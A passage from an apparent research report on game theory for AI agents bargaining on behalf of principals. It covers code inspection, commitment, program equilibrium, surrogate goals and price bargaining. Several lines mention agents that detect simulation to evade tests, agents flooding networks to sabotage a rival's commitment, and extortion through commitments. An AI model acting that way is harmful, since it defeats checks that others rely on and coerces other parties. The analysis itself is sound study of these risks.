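| 7 | 7% | 5/6 | 16.25 | 25 |
| 14 | 14% | 5/6 | 7.50 | 25 |
| 20 | 20% | 5/6 | 0 | 25 |

The cheating rate is *c*/100, so halving the cost of a check halves the cheating. Alice's checking rate stays the same whatever a check costs, because it has to keep the company indifferent between earning 25 honestly and cheating for a chance at 150, and neither number depends on *c*. Her expected payoff is 25 − 1.25*c*, which reaches zero at *c* = 20. Above that cost, she does better to walk away.

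Alice therefore keeps all the savings from a cheaper check. A company whose code costs 30 to inspect has a strong reason to bring the cost below 20, since its own payoff rises from 0 to 25, but in this equilibrium it gains nothing more by reducing the cost to 1. Someone negotiating with a company whose code is barely worth the cost of inspecting should probably ask for better documentation.

The formulas carry over to other deals of the same form. Suppose an honest installation would leave the household 600 better off than its next best option, and it would lose its 3,000 deposit if the firm cheated. The firm makes 900 from an honest job or 3,000 by keeping the deposit. The household should pay at most

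(600 × 3,000) / (600 + 3,000) = 500

for a check that reveals what the firm will do. If an auditor charges 150, the firm cheats in 150/3,000, or 5%, of deals. The household checks in 1 − 900/3,000, or 70%, of them and expects to gain 420 on average.

### Checking the side that has nothing left to do

Suppose the company can pay to learn what Alice will do, but she can't check the company. Cheating is a best response for the company whether or not she hands over her savings, so learning her choice is worth nothing to it, and Alice still walks away. Checking solves a promise problem when the side that must be trusted is the one that can be checked.

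### Games in which one side can only lose

In a *zero-sum* game, whatever one player gains the other loses. Suppose the verifiable side picks a number from 1 to 10 and the checker tries to guess it. The checker wins 1 from the other player if it guesses correctly and loses 1 to that player otherwise. Without a check, it is right one time in ten and loses 0.8 per round on average. If checking reduces its payoff by 0.5, it is right every time and gains 0.5 per round overall, while the other player loses 1.

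Kovařík and colleagues prove that in every zero-sum game, the option to check never leaves the checker worse off than in the original game and never leaves the verifiable side better off. Haggling is close to zero-sum once both sides are certain to trade at some price. If the installation firm would accept anything above 8,300 and the household would pay up to 9,800, each extra 100 that one side gains comes from the other. The firm therefore has no reason to open its pricing instructions to checking, though it may have a good reason to open its refund rule.

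### The advantage of committing first

The side that can be verified can also gain at the checker's expense. Economists call this *Stackelberg leadership*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who showed in 1934 that a firm can profit by visibly committing to a large output before its rival decides how much to produce.

Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer (2014), in *How the Value of Information Shapes the Value of Commitment*, describe two firms that sell the same product. If they choose their output at the same time, each produces a moderate amount and earns 6. If one can commit to a large output and the other can see it, the follower's best response is to produce less. The leader then earns 7 and the follower 2. The follower earns 4 less despite having more information, because the leader knows the follower can see its choice. A follower that could look in secret would not suffer this loss.

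The result also depends on how confident the leader is that the follower can see its output. In a version where the leader is unsure, committing to the large output is an equilibrium only if the chance that the follower can see it is at least three in four. If the chance is two in three or less, the leader goes back to the moderate output and both earn 6.

In the *commitment game* of Kovařík and colleagues, the checker loses in the same way. The payoffs fit a buyer that orders either standard or custom parts from a supplier that must set up its production line beforehand. The supplier earns 3 from a custom order and 1 from a standard one, but setting up for custom parts costs it 1. The buyer gets no value from parts that don't match what it planned for.

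| Buyer's payoff, supplier's payoff | Supplier sets up for standard parts | Supplier sets up for custom parts |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer orders custom | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Buyer orders standard | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

If the buyer can't see the set-up, the supplier saves 1 by setting up for standard parts, whatever the buyer orders. The buyer knows this and orders standard parts, so the buyer gets 2 and the supplier gets 1. If the buyer can look for free before ordering, the supplier can set up for custom parts. The buyer sees that a standard order would be worthless to it and orders custom parts, so the buyer gets 1 and the supplier gets 2. Being able to look leaves the buyer 1 worse off, even though looking is free and voluntary.

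A small cost of looking doesn't protect the buyer. If looking costs 0.2, there is an equilibrium in which the supplier sets up for custom parts 90% of the time and the buyer looks half the time. The buyer's expected payoff is then 0.9 and the supplier's is 2. The original result also remains an equilibrium, because a buyer who is sure the line makes standard parts has no reason to look. But if someone else paid the buyer to look every time, that equilibrium would disappear. A buyer in this position should place its order before it has access to the supplier's program, or credibly refuse to look.

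Leadership can also benefit both sides. When two scheduling agents only need to agree on a time, and one time is better for both, paying one agent to read the other removes the equilibria in which they choose the worse time. But in Chicken, where each driver wants the other to swerve, the same subsidy removes the equilibrium in which the readable driver swerves and leaves the one in which the checker does.

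### Why an imperfect check can still work

Economists have argued for decades about whether this advantage survives when observation is imperfect. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in what the follower sees eliminates it. Morgan and Vardy (2013) found the same in many standard games when the follower has to pay a small cost to look. A follower who is certain what the leader has done won't pay to confirm it or give weight to a noisy signal that suggests otherwise. The leader can then change its action without the follower responding, so the commitment no longer influences what the follower does.

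The argument about noise holds only if neither side randomises. *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment* proves that Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, with some randomising, that is close to the Stackelberg result when the noise is small. Similarly, in the trust game the company has to cheat now and then, because otherwise Alice would stop checking.

No real company would decide at random whether to cheat its customers, but checking can be worthwhile even if none does. Hörtnagl and Kerschbamer argue that people are nearly always at least slightly unsure about someone else's rationality, preferences or beliefs, so checking is nearly always worth something. Suppose one company in ten would cheat Alice whatever the consequences. A check is then worth at least 10 to her, which is more than it costs, so she always checks. Every company that responds to incentives then always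 cooperates. Alice expects 25 × 0.9 − 7 = 15.5, only slightly less than before.

The evidence on human behaviour also favours commitment. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports a laboratory test in which experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. Morgan and Vardy found that, in theory, commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational. Neither result shows how AI agents would behave, but together they suggest that a check is worth having even if it is slightly noisy or costly.

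### Checks that destroy a venture

Easy checking can leave both sides worse off when it reveals something that should stay secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe a joint venture that earns each partner 100. The verifiable partner keeps its share in an account protected by a four-letter password. If the other partner guessed the password, it could steal the money and end up with 200. But there are 456,976 possible passwords, and a wrong guess means prison, with a payoff of −999. Without a check, the other partner doesn't guess, and the venture goes ahead.

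If the other partner can simulate the verifiable one for less than 100, it can learn the password and steal the money at a profit. The verifiable partner expects this and refuses to take part, so both lose the 100 they would have earned. Both would prefer simulation to be too expensive to use.

A firm that opens its agent to inspection could expose secrets such as an access key, a customer list or the lowest price it would accept. It should therefore let inspectors see the code that carries out its promise and keep the secrets elsewhere.

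Sometimes a moderate checking cost is best. In another of their examples, Bob can offer Alice either a rigged guessing game or an honest joint venture that involves a password. Alice walks away if she can't check, because she fears the game is rigged, and Bob walks away if checking is free, because he fears she will steal the password. If checking costs 101, it is worthwhile for Alice as a way to avoid the rigged game, but not just to steal the password. She then checks about a quarter of the time, Bob nearly always offers the honest venture, and the expected payoffs are about 100 for Alice and 75 for Bob.

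### Predicting the effect

Kovařík and colleagues identify a class of games, called *generalised trust games*, in which checking can always help both sides if it takes few resources. These games are defined by what would happen if the verifiable side could publicly bind itself to one action before the other side chose its best response. Every equilibrium with such a commitment would leave both sides strictly better off than every equilibrium of the original game.

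They prove that in any such game, if *c* is low enough, there is an equilibrium with some checking that both sides strictly prefer to any equilibrium without it. The proof also requires that whenever the checker has two equally good responses to an action, the choice between them makes no difference to the verifiable side. As in Alice's case, the theorem guarantees that a better equilibrium exists, but not that the players will find it.

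The definition can be applied to the games above. Payoffs are for the checker and then the verifiable side.

| Game | Original equilibrium | With a public commitment | Do both gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice and the company | 0, 0 | 25, 25 | Yes |
| Guessing a number from 1 to 10 | −0.8, 0.8 | 1, −1 | Only the checker |
| Ordering parts | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | Only the verifiable side |
| Venture with a password | 100, 100 | 0, 0 | Neither |

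Kovařík and colleagues prove that, for games in general, deciding whether checking adds an equilibrium at least as good for both sides as all the original ones is co-NP-hard, so unless P equals NP, no method can answer the question quickly for every game. But if the payoffs contain no ties or similar coincidences and checking uses few resources, a computer can find every equilibrium in time proportional to the number of cells in the payoff table, and each side uses at most two actions in those equilibria. A deal that fits in a small table is therefore easy to analyse. A long negotiation may have too many possible plans to list, so it makes sense to analyse one promise at a time.

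### Agents that randomise

So far, we have assumed that a check reveals exactly what the AI will do. But an agent built on a language model usually makes some random choices, so an inspector may be able to learn only the probability of each action. Kovařík and colleagues studied this case in their 2024 paper. In the basic trust game, knowing only the probabilities removes the benefit of checking.

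Suppose the company replaces an honest program with one that cheats 20% of the time, using a random number that nobody can predict. Alice pays 7 to check the program and learns the odds. Handing over the money is now worth 0.8 × 25 − 0.2 × 100 = 0 to her, the same as walking away, and the 7 is gone either way. If the company lowers the cheating rate slightly, she will hand it over. The company then expects about 50 instead of 25, so it gains by switching programs. But Alice can foresee that a check would cost her 7 and gain her almost nothing, so she doesn't check, and without a check she walks away.

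The 2024 paper proves that, under a mild condition, learning only the odds can't create an equilibrium better for both sides if the verifiable side sees the checker's move before responding. Most deals in which one side pays first and the other performs later work this way.

Checking can still help if Alice can limit her exposure without the robot noticing. In the paper's example, if Alice trusts the robot fully, each side earns 20 when it cooperates, and Alice loses 100 to its owner when it cheats. Alice could instead secretly keep her business somewhere with higher taxes but safer banks. Each side would then earn 10 if the robot cooperated, and Alice would lose only 25 to the owner if it cheated. The owner can no longer have the robot cheat as often, because if it cooperates less than about 88.2% of the time, Alice will switch to the safer option after a check.

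With a check that costs 2, this gives an equilibrium in which both sides profit. The owner uses the 88.2% robot 92% of the time and a robot that always cheats the other 8%. Alice checks about 31% of the time and otherwise uses the safer option without checking. Her expected payoff is about 3.4 and the owner's is about 17.2. Her choice has to stay secret, because if the robot could see which option she had chosen, it could cheat more when she trusted it fully, and the negative result would apply again.

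The 2024 paper finds that checking can also help when the two sides must agree on which project to pursue as well as trust each other. Even the venture with the password can go ahead if the verifiable partner generates its password at random, because the other partner can then study its program without learning the password.

A firm that wants others to trust its agent should therefore use randomness to protect secrets, but not in the code that carries out its promises.

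### A short decision procedure

A principal deciding whether to pay for a check, or to open its own agent to one, can work through these steps.

1. Identify who could still profit by breaking a promise after the other side has committed itself. If that side can't be checked, verifying the other one won't make the promise safer.
2. Ask whether the verifiable side could change its behaviour without the checker noticing. If it could, treat its promise as unverified.
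3. Write down both sides' payoffs for the promise in question. Then work out what would happen if the verifiable side publicly bound itself to one action and the other side responded as it liked. If both would gain, cheap checking is promising. If only the verifiable side would gain, the checker may do better to commit first or refuse to look. If only the checker would gain, the verifiable side should keep its program closed.
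4. List everything else the check would reveal. If this includes keys, passwords or a lowest acceptable price, narrow the inspection to the code that carries out the promise.
5. Find out whether that code makes any random choices that the checker can't predict. If it does, ask for a version without them.
6. Compare the cost with the most the check could be worth. In a deal like Alice's, multiply the gain from an honest deal by the loss from a dishonest one and divide by their sum. If the check costs more than that, ask the verifiable side to pay part of the cost or offer a deposit instead.

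## Write commitments that respond to the other agent

An agent can read the other agent's program and choose its action based on what it finds, rather than only publishing a fixed plan for others to check. Its principal can then commit it to a rule such as "we cooperate if your program would cooperate with ours".

Suppose two laboratories want to swap datasets. Their agents send the files at the same time, and either could send junk. With the payoffs in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), each lab gets 3 if both send genuine data and 1 if both send junk. If only one sends junk, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so both labs send junk and each gets 1.

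In a *program game*, each principal submits a program instead of an action. Each program receives the other's source code and then acts. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs where neither principal would gain by submitting a different one.

### Programs that recognise a copy

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004 with a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. When both labs submit this program, both send genuine data and get 3. A lab that submits anything else receives junk and gets at most 1, so neither lab gains by switching. Two programs that always send junk are also in equilibrium, as in the original game.

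*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) calls cooperation that depends on identical programs extremely fragile. Two programs written with the same intention will defect against each other if their code differs even slightly. The labs would therefore have to agree beforehand on a single file, character for character.

### Programs that look for a proof

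A more tolerant program responds to what the other program will do, regardless of how its code is written. *DupocBot*, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation", searches all proofs up to a fixed length for one showing that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. No program can exploit DupocBot by defecting when it cooperates, because DupocBot uses a system of arithmetic that proves only true statements.

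DupocBot cooperates with its own copy, though the reason is harder to see. Each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on what the other can prove about the first. Both proof searches succeed because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955: if a system can prove that a statement would be true if it had a proof, then the system can prove the statement itself.

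If the statement "DupocBot cooperates with its copy" has a short enough proof, DupocBot's search will find it and DupocBot will cooperate, making the statement true. This follows from the code, and the proof system can prove it too. By Löb's theorem, the system can then prove the statement itself, so the search finds a proof and both copies cooperate. Because the search stops at a fixed length, the full argument uses a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, and it works once the limit is large enough.

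Duclaux and colleagues checked this result by computer and also showed that DupocBot defects against *CupodBot*, which cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns each program into the other and any proof into another of the same length, so the two programs must take opposite actions. Since no program can exploit DupocBot, CupodBot is the one that cooperates, and it gets nothing. A principal drafting a commitment should therefore require proof that the other agent will cooperate, because a lack of proof that it will defect is not enough.

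Like other formal checks, such proofs suit short pieces of ordinary code better than large neural networks, as Cooper and colleagues point out.

### Programs that simulate each other

An agent can often run a program even when nobody can prove anything about it. But if each program simulates the other before acting, every simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed ending the chain at random. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without running a simulation. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response.

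When two copies meet, one simulates the other, which may simulate the first again, until a copy cooperates outright. The copy simulating it responds by cooperating, and so does every copy further up the chain. Both labs therefore send genuine data every time. With ε at 5%, this takes an average of 19 nested simulations each, or (1 − ε)/ε. A lab that always sends junk receives genuine data only when the other program skips the simulation, so its expected payoff is 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 instead of 3. Lowering ε to 1% would reduce this payoff to 1.04 but raise the average number of simulations to 99.

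This method treats programs that behave the same way as equivalent. Like other tests, it fails if a program can detect that it is being simulated, as DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) warn in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*.

Negotiations among three or more agents are harder. If each program simulates two others, every simulation starts nearly two more on average, and the number of simulations grows exponentially. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so all the simulations stop at the same depth.

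### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz also proved which deals a program equilibrium can support, a kind of result called a *folk theorem*. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a program equilibrium can give the players a set of average payoffs if and only if two conditions hold. The players must be able to produce those payoffs by choosing their actions independently, with or without randomising, and each player must get at least its *minimax* payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold it to when it responds as well as it can.

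A lab that receives junk can still get 1 by sending junk, so the minimax payoff in the data swap is 1. A deal that gives each lab 3 is well above that minimum, but much less equal deals also exceed it. For example, if one lab always sends genuine data and the other does so half the time, the first expects 1.5 and the second expects 4. Suitable programs could enforce either deal, so even when readable code makes cooperation possible, the principals still have to settle who gets what.

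The theorem also requires that each program receive the other's complete code and be certain to finish. Each principal must be sure that the code it saw is the code that runs. Attestation can provide some of this assurance if the hardware resists tampering. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, doubts that code-reading will work well for systems built like today's, because they may be as opaque to each other as human brains are. Simulation avoids some of that difficulty, but Cooper and colleagues prove that programs relying on it can't reach every deal the theorem covers unless they share random numbers.

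### When an agent sees only part of the other's program

Most agents will know something about each other but not everything. Duclaux and colleagues model this with a *transparency map*. For each program one side might submit, the map specifies what the other side's program will believe about it, as a list of possible programs and their probabilities. A side is fully readable if the map always identifies its true program with certainty, while a map that gives the same list for every program reveals nothing. In between, a household might learn that an installation firm has a 90% chance of running the program with the refund rule and a 10% chance of running one without it.

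They studied the Prisoner's Dilemma between these extremes, with eight programs and equal transparency on both sides. Each program cooperated only if the probability that it faced a program it would cooperate with reached a threshold. With an 80% threshold, full cooperation became an equilibrium once information about behaviour removed 48% of the uncertainty over which program the other side was running. With a 50% threshold, removing 14% was enough. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency.

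The most important question for a negotiator is what the other side can change unseen. A player has *undetectable deviations* if it can always switch to a program that looks the same to the other side but takes whatever action the player wants. An agent on a closed service has them if its operator can edit its instructions without any visible change. An agent that others know only from tests also has them in every situation the tests don't cover.

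A program can reward or punish only behaviour it can detect, so if both players can deviate undetected, program equilibrium offers no gains, at least if neither side randomises.

### When only one side is readable

Duclaux and colleagues also prove half of what is needed for a one-sided negotiation. If one player can deviate without being detected, its action in any equilibrium where neither player randomises must be a best response to the other's action. The other half, which concerns the readable player, is derived in this report.

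Suppose one side is fully readable and the other reveals nothing about its program. Both submit their programs at the same time, and neither randomises. An outcome can then be an equilibrium exactly when both of these conditions hold:

- The unreadable side's action is a best response to the readable side's action.
- The readable side gets at least its *guarantee*, the most it can be sure of getting with one action. To find the guarantee, take the worst result of each action and choose the best of those.

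Both conditions are necessary. If the unreadable side's action weren't a best response, that side could switch to a better one, and the readable program would act as before because it couldn't detect the switch. If the readable side got less than its guarantee, it could do better by submitting a program that always takes the action that secures that guarantee, however the other program responded.

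The conditions are also sufficient. Suppose the readable program always takes its action in the proposed outcome. If the unreadable program finds exactly that program, it takes its own action in the outcome. Otherwise, it predicts the other side's action and chooses the response that is worst for the readable side. The unreadable side can't gain by switching programs, because it is already playing a best response to a fixed action. If the readable side switches, it gets the worst payoff its new action allows, which is never more than its guarantee.

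In the data swap, the unreadable lab's best response is always to send junk. The readable lab can guarantee a payoff of 1 by sending junk too, and would get 0 for sending genuine data. So both send junk, even though one lab has published its code.

In the trust game, the trade can go ahead if the company is the readable side. The company's guarantee is 0, because Alice can always walk away. If Alice can see that the company's AI will cooperate, her best response is to hand over the money, and the company gets 25, which is more than its guarantee. If only Alice is readable, she still walks away, because the company's best response to her trust is to cheat.

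The results differ because both labs can cheat, while in the trust game only the company can. Making one side readable removes only that side's temptation. (As with paid checks, the equilibrium in which Alice walks away also remains.)

### The demand game

Readability works differently when nobody can cheat and the two sides want different deals. Suppose a supplier will sell ten pallets of a scarce part to two manufacturers if their agents agree by noon on how to divide the pallets. Each agent makes a high or a low demand.

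| Readable agent's pallets, unreadable agent's pallets | Unreadable agent demands high | Unreadable agent demands low |
|---|---|---|
| Readable agent demands high | 0, 0 | 8, 2 |
| Readable agent demands low | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |

If both agents were readable, they could secure the equal split. Each would submit a program that makes a low demand if the other program is an exact copy of itself and a high demand otherwise. An agent that submitted a different program would face a high demand and get at most 2.

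When only one agent is readable, the equal split is no longer an equilibrium, because the unreadable agent does best by answering a low demand with a high one. The readable agent can guarantee itself 2 by demanding low. Both unequal splits meet the two conditions, so either agent could end up with 8.

| Game | Neither side readable | One side readable | Both sides readable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data swap | Both send junk | Both send junk | Both send junk, or both send genuine data |
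| Trust game | Alice walks away | Trade is possible only if the company is readable | Trade is possible |
| Demand game | One agent gets 8 and the other 2 | One agent gets 8 and the other 2 | The equal split is also possible |

If the unreadable agent can still choose its move, the readable agent can publish a program that always makes the high demand. The unreadable agent's best response is then to take 2, which gives the readable side the advantage of a Stackelberg leader.

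Suppose the unreadable agent has already committed to "high". Its principal gave it an instruction the evening before that it can't change, and is now on a long flight. The agent explains this to the readable agent, which can't verify the message, so it ignores it and also commits to "high". Neither can back down, so they have no deal by noon and the supplier sells all ten pallets to someone else.

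The readable agent may have been right to take the risk. Let *q* be the probability that the unreadable agent has locked in "high". If the readable agent commits to "high", it gets 8(1 − *q*) on average. If it demands low, it gets 2 either way, because an unreadable agent that hasn't locked in would still respond with a high demand. So the high demand is better whenever *q* is below 3/4. If *q* is 1/2, the readable agent expects 4 instead of 2, but half of such negotiations end with neither agent getting any pallets.

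The unreadable agent has less excuse.

| Unreadable agent's pallets | Readable agent commits to high | Readable agent commits to low |
|---|---|---|
| It has locked in high | 0 | 8 |
| It reads the other program, then responds | 2 | 8 |

An agent that can't prove its commitments never earns more by locking in early, because the readable agent can't respond to a commitment it can't see. Its principal should leave it free to read the other side's program and respond. If the principal insists on a minimum share, it should find a way to prove that commitment before the other side commits.

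### Races to commit

Commitments that both sides can prove may also conflict if the proof arrives too late. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a London research group that studies conflict between AI systems, treats this as a central problem. In the group's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done. If both lock in their demands during that delay, they are stuck with claims to 120% of the resource.

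DiGiovanni points out that the other side could exploit a revocable commitment. If each system demands 60% unless the other has locked in an incompatible demand, either one could make a high demand on purpose to trigger the exception. In the pallet negotiation, if the readable agent demands high but switches to low when it meets resistance, an opponent that is still free to choose will resist, and the readable agent will get 2 instead of 8.

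The advantage of committing first may also encourage sabotage. In *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) expect agents to compete to be the Stackelberg leader, the one who commits first. An agent might, for example, flood the network so that an intermediary never sees the other side's commitment. They compare this with blockchains, where whoever decides the order of transactions can see a pending trade and insert a profitable one just before it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that the ability to make credible commitments can enable extortion and brinkmanship, and prevent recourse when the stakes are high.

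Full transparency doesn't always prevent conflicting commitments either. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) gives the example of two assistants scheduling a meeting. One slot is worth 3 to the first principal and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 and 3, and a third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the principals don't meet and get nothing. Each principal believes the other will probably submit a program that gives way to any program that always insists on its own principal's favourite slot. Both therefore submit programs that always insist, and the meeting never happens. The programs can read each other perfectly, but only after the principals can no longer change them.

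DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) divides such encounters into two phases. The agents start bargaining once each knows which single program the other has committed to. Before then, an agent can commit to part of a program, for example by ruling out any share below half. It can also spend time preparing, or open and close the channels through which it learns about the other's commitments. Closing a channel can be a defence, because the other side has less reason to commit to a high demand if that commitment can't influence the agent. But if both sides close their channels, each may commit without knowing what the other has committed to.

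The model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information. DiGiovanni doesn't expect more realistic assumptions to change which remedies look most promising. One-sided verification may be an exception. The readable agent never learns the other's program, so the model's bargaining phase never begins. An unreadable agent also can't defend itself by closing a channel, because it can't show that it has stopped listening.

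### Fallbacks and surrogate goals

The group's main proposal is *safe Pareto improvements*, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave every side at least as well off, whatever strategies they started with. In an example from *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, two principals tell their representatives not to raise armies, but to treat a conflict without armies as if it were as bad as a war. The representatives bargain as they would have otherwise, but a failure to agree does less damage.

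A *renegotiation program* applies the same idea through a fallback. It first calculates the outcome if both sides used their usual strategies. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, they switch to it. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, each player does at least as well by also accepting some fallbacks that guarantee each side at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. An outcome is efficient if neither side could gain without the other losing.

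In the pallet negotiation, the efficient outcomes give an agent 8, 5 or 2 pallets, so the guarantee is 2. Two agents that both demanded high could fall back to 2 pallets each and leave the other 6 with the supplier. With a fallback this low, an agent gains nothing by holding out instead of conceding and taking 2. If the fallback were 5 each, an agent that would otherwise have conceded would hold out to get 5.

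Even this fallback can lead an agent to demand more. Suppose the readable agent thinks there is an 80% chance that the other has locked in "high". Without a fallback, a high demand earns it an average of 8 × 0.2 = 1.6, so it demands low and the other agent gets 8. With a fallback of two pallets each, a high demand earns it an average of 8 × 0.2 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.2, so it demands high and the other agent gets only 2. A principal who expects this may refuse to include the fallback. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists this incentive as one of three obstacles. The other two are that agents may worry about signalling aggressiveness and may disagree about which improvement to adopt.

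The proof also assumes each side can verify how the other's program would have responded to different commitments, which an unreadable agent can't show. In a simple case, the readable agent could instead publish a standing offer that the other accepts by message. If both demands are high, for example, it could offer to take two pallets and give the other agent one. An agent that has locked in "high" would get 1 instead of nothing, as long as its instructions allow it to accept. An agent that is still free to choose would do better to concede and take 2.

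*Surrogate goals* are better suited to one-sided verification, because only the threatened side's agent needs to be verifiable. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) describes a rival who threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising unless Bob's business leaves a local market. Bob gives his agent the additional goal of preventing the rival from burning $100. The agent must care about this exactly as much as about preventing the advertising. The rival can then threaten to burn the money instead and be just as likely to get its way. If the agent refuses and the rival burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed. But the rival has no reason to change its threat unless Bob can prove that his agent would respond to both threats the same way.

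Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could do this in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. Instructing the model to adopt the goal worked much less well than further training or a three-step procedure. The first step is a call to the model that detects a threat to burn money, and the second is a call that translates it into the ordinary threat. A third call responds to the translated threat without being told that the original was harmless, since that information might make the model less willing to give in. The three-step procedure also had the fewest side effects in other situations. It may also be easier for a rival to verify, because the steps are visible in the code around the model.

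A surrogate goal makes a failed threat less harmful, but it doesn't stop the rival from making threats or the agent from giving in. The rival might also keep threatening to run the advertisements, since both threats are equally effective. Bob could make his agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if the rival never noticed the surrogate goal, Bob's agent would then respond differently to threats that could really hurt him.

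### Disclosure that depends on the other side's program

Commitments can also control what an agent reveals. DiGiovanni and Clifton give the example of two countries close to war over a piece of territory. The second country knows whether its army is strong, but the first does not. If the army is strong, an inspection could prove it and let the two countries agree on a division without fighting. But the inspection would also reveal which of two locations is the second country's weak point. The first country would attack if it knew the location, but it wouldn't attack on a guess, because it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. A strong second country therefore refuses the inspection, and the two go to war if the first country already thought strength was unlikely.

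DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this with *conditional disclosure*. Each side's program reveals its private information only to a program that has committed to the agreed deal and to disclosing its own information. They prove another folk theorem for such programs. In equilibrium, the programs can reach any feasible deal that gives each side at least as much as it could expect, given what it knows, if the others punished it. This includes every efficient deal, even those that private information would otherwise prevent.

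Their practical version builds on Oesterheld's simulations. The programs sometimes disclose and cooperate outright so that the simulations can end. A cheat can exploit this to gain at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1 times the largest payoff in the game, which is about 2% of that payoff if ε is 1% and about 11% if ε is 5%.

When only one agent is readable, conditional disclosure works in only one direction, because being readable makes it safer for others to share secrets with an agent but doesn't help the agent protect its own. Suppose a parts maker could prove that it has no spare capacity by opening its order book, which also contains its customers' names. If the buyer's agent is readable, the parts maker can confirm that the agent will check the capacity and then erase the file, even if the parts maker's own agent is unreadable. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives a commitment to erase private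 information as an example of how an AI system could become more trustworthy. If the buyer's agent is unreadable, the parts maker has to either risk revealing the names or keep the order book private.

It may even expose them, unless the principal keeps them apart from the code it shares.

DiGiovanni and Clifton also propose a secure box in which copies of the two agents read each other's full code. The copies report only the actions and disclosures that each side's commitments allow. If a copy tries to send out anything the other side has refused to disclose, the box deletes its contents.

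Such a box could help if a principal keeps its agent closed only to protect secrets. It wouldn't be enough for an agent that calls a commercial model through an API, unless the model's provider also took part. Leskelä suggests that a chain of trust might help agents that can't verify each other directly. If A and B can trust each other, and B and C can too, A and C can make agreements through B. In the heat-pump negotiation, B could be an auditor that the installation firm trusts and that has permission to inspect the household's closed service.

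## Bargain over a price when one side can prove its claims

Most haggling is about what an item cost the seller and what it is worth to the buyer, and an agent's code usually can't show either figure, even though it can show how the agent will act. Suppose a workshop's agent is selling a spare part to a factory's agent. The workshop's cost and the factory's value are independent, and each is equally likely to be anywhere between $0 and $1,000. If both agents could see both figures, they would trade whenever the value exceeded the cost, which happens half the time. Their combined gain would average about $167 per negotiation, counting those without a trade as zero.

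### When neither side can prove anything

In 1983 Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no bargaining rules can capture all of that gain. Their theorem applies when the cost and the value are independent, each can fall anywhere within a range, and the ranges overlap, so that trade is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not. No rules can then meet all four of these conditions:

- The sides trade exactly when the value exceeds the cost.
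- Each side plays a best response, given its own private figure.
- Neither side, knowing its own figure, expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the deal adds money.

The obstacle is the cost of getting both sides to be honest. The factory will reveal its true value only if doing so can't raise what it pays. The simplest way to ensure this is to charge it the workshop's cost, which gives the factory the whole gain from the trade. Similarly, the workshop will reveal its true cost if it receives the factory's value, which gives it the whole gain too. Together, the two sides then receive twice the gain the trade creates. Other payment schemes can move money from one case to another, but they can't pay out less on average, so honest bargaining would require an average subsidy of $167 per negotiation.

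Without a subsidy, the best rules let the two sides trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 1/4, or $250. The difference *d* between value and cost has density 1 − *d* when it is positive, so the average gain is

∫ *d*(1 − *d*) d*d*, from 1/4 to 1, = 9/64.

This is 27/32, or about 84%, of the possible 1/6. Chatterjee and Samuelson analysed a simple game of sealed offers in the same year, and it has an equilibrium that achieves this share. The factory bids two-thirds of its value plus $83, the workshop asks for two-thirds of its cost plus $250, and they trade at the midpoint if the bid is at least as high as the ask. If the part is worth $800 and costs $600, the bid is $617 and the ask is $650, so they don't trade and miss a gain of $200. Only 56% of the worthwhile trades take place, but the ones that fail are those with the smallest gains.

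### When the seller proves its cost

Now suppose the workshop can prove its exact cost for free, while the factory's value stays private. Fully efficient trade becomes possible, but the factory gets the whole gain.

Say the cost is $400. Under efficient rules, the workshop must sell the part to every factory that values it at more than $400. All of those factories must pay the same price, because otherwise each would claim whichever value got it the lowest price. No factory will pay more than its value, which could be barely above $400, so the price has to be $400. The factory gains $180 on average and the workshop gains nothing. Because the workshop can prove its cost, it no longer has to be paid to report it honestly, but the factory still has to be paid to be honest about its value.

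This result assumes that the factory already knows what the part is worth to it and can walk away, that nobody subsidises the deal, and that some possible factories value the part at barely more than it costs. The workshop can look for a case where one of these assumptions fails. If every factory would pay at least $550, the workshop can charge $550 without losing a sale. If the machine hasn't broken yet and the factory doesn't know how badly it will need the part, the workshop can charge a fee of up to $180 for the right to buy the part later at $400.

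The workshop can also accept a few lost sales. A price of $500 excludes factories with values between $400 and $500, but those trades would have created very little. The share of the possible gains that a markup destroys is

(markup / (1,000 − cost))²,

which is 1/36, or less than 3%, in this case. The workshop would expect to earn $50.

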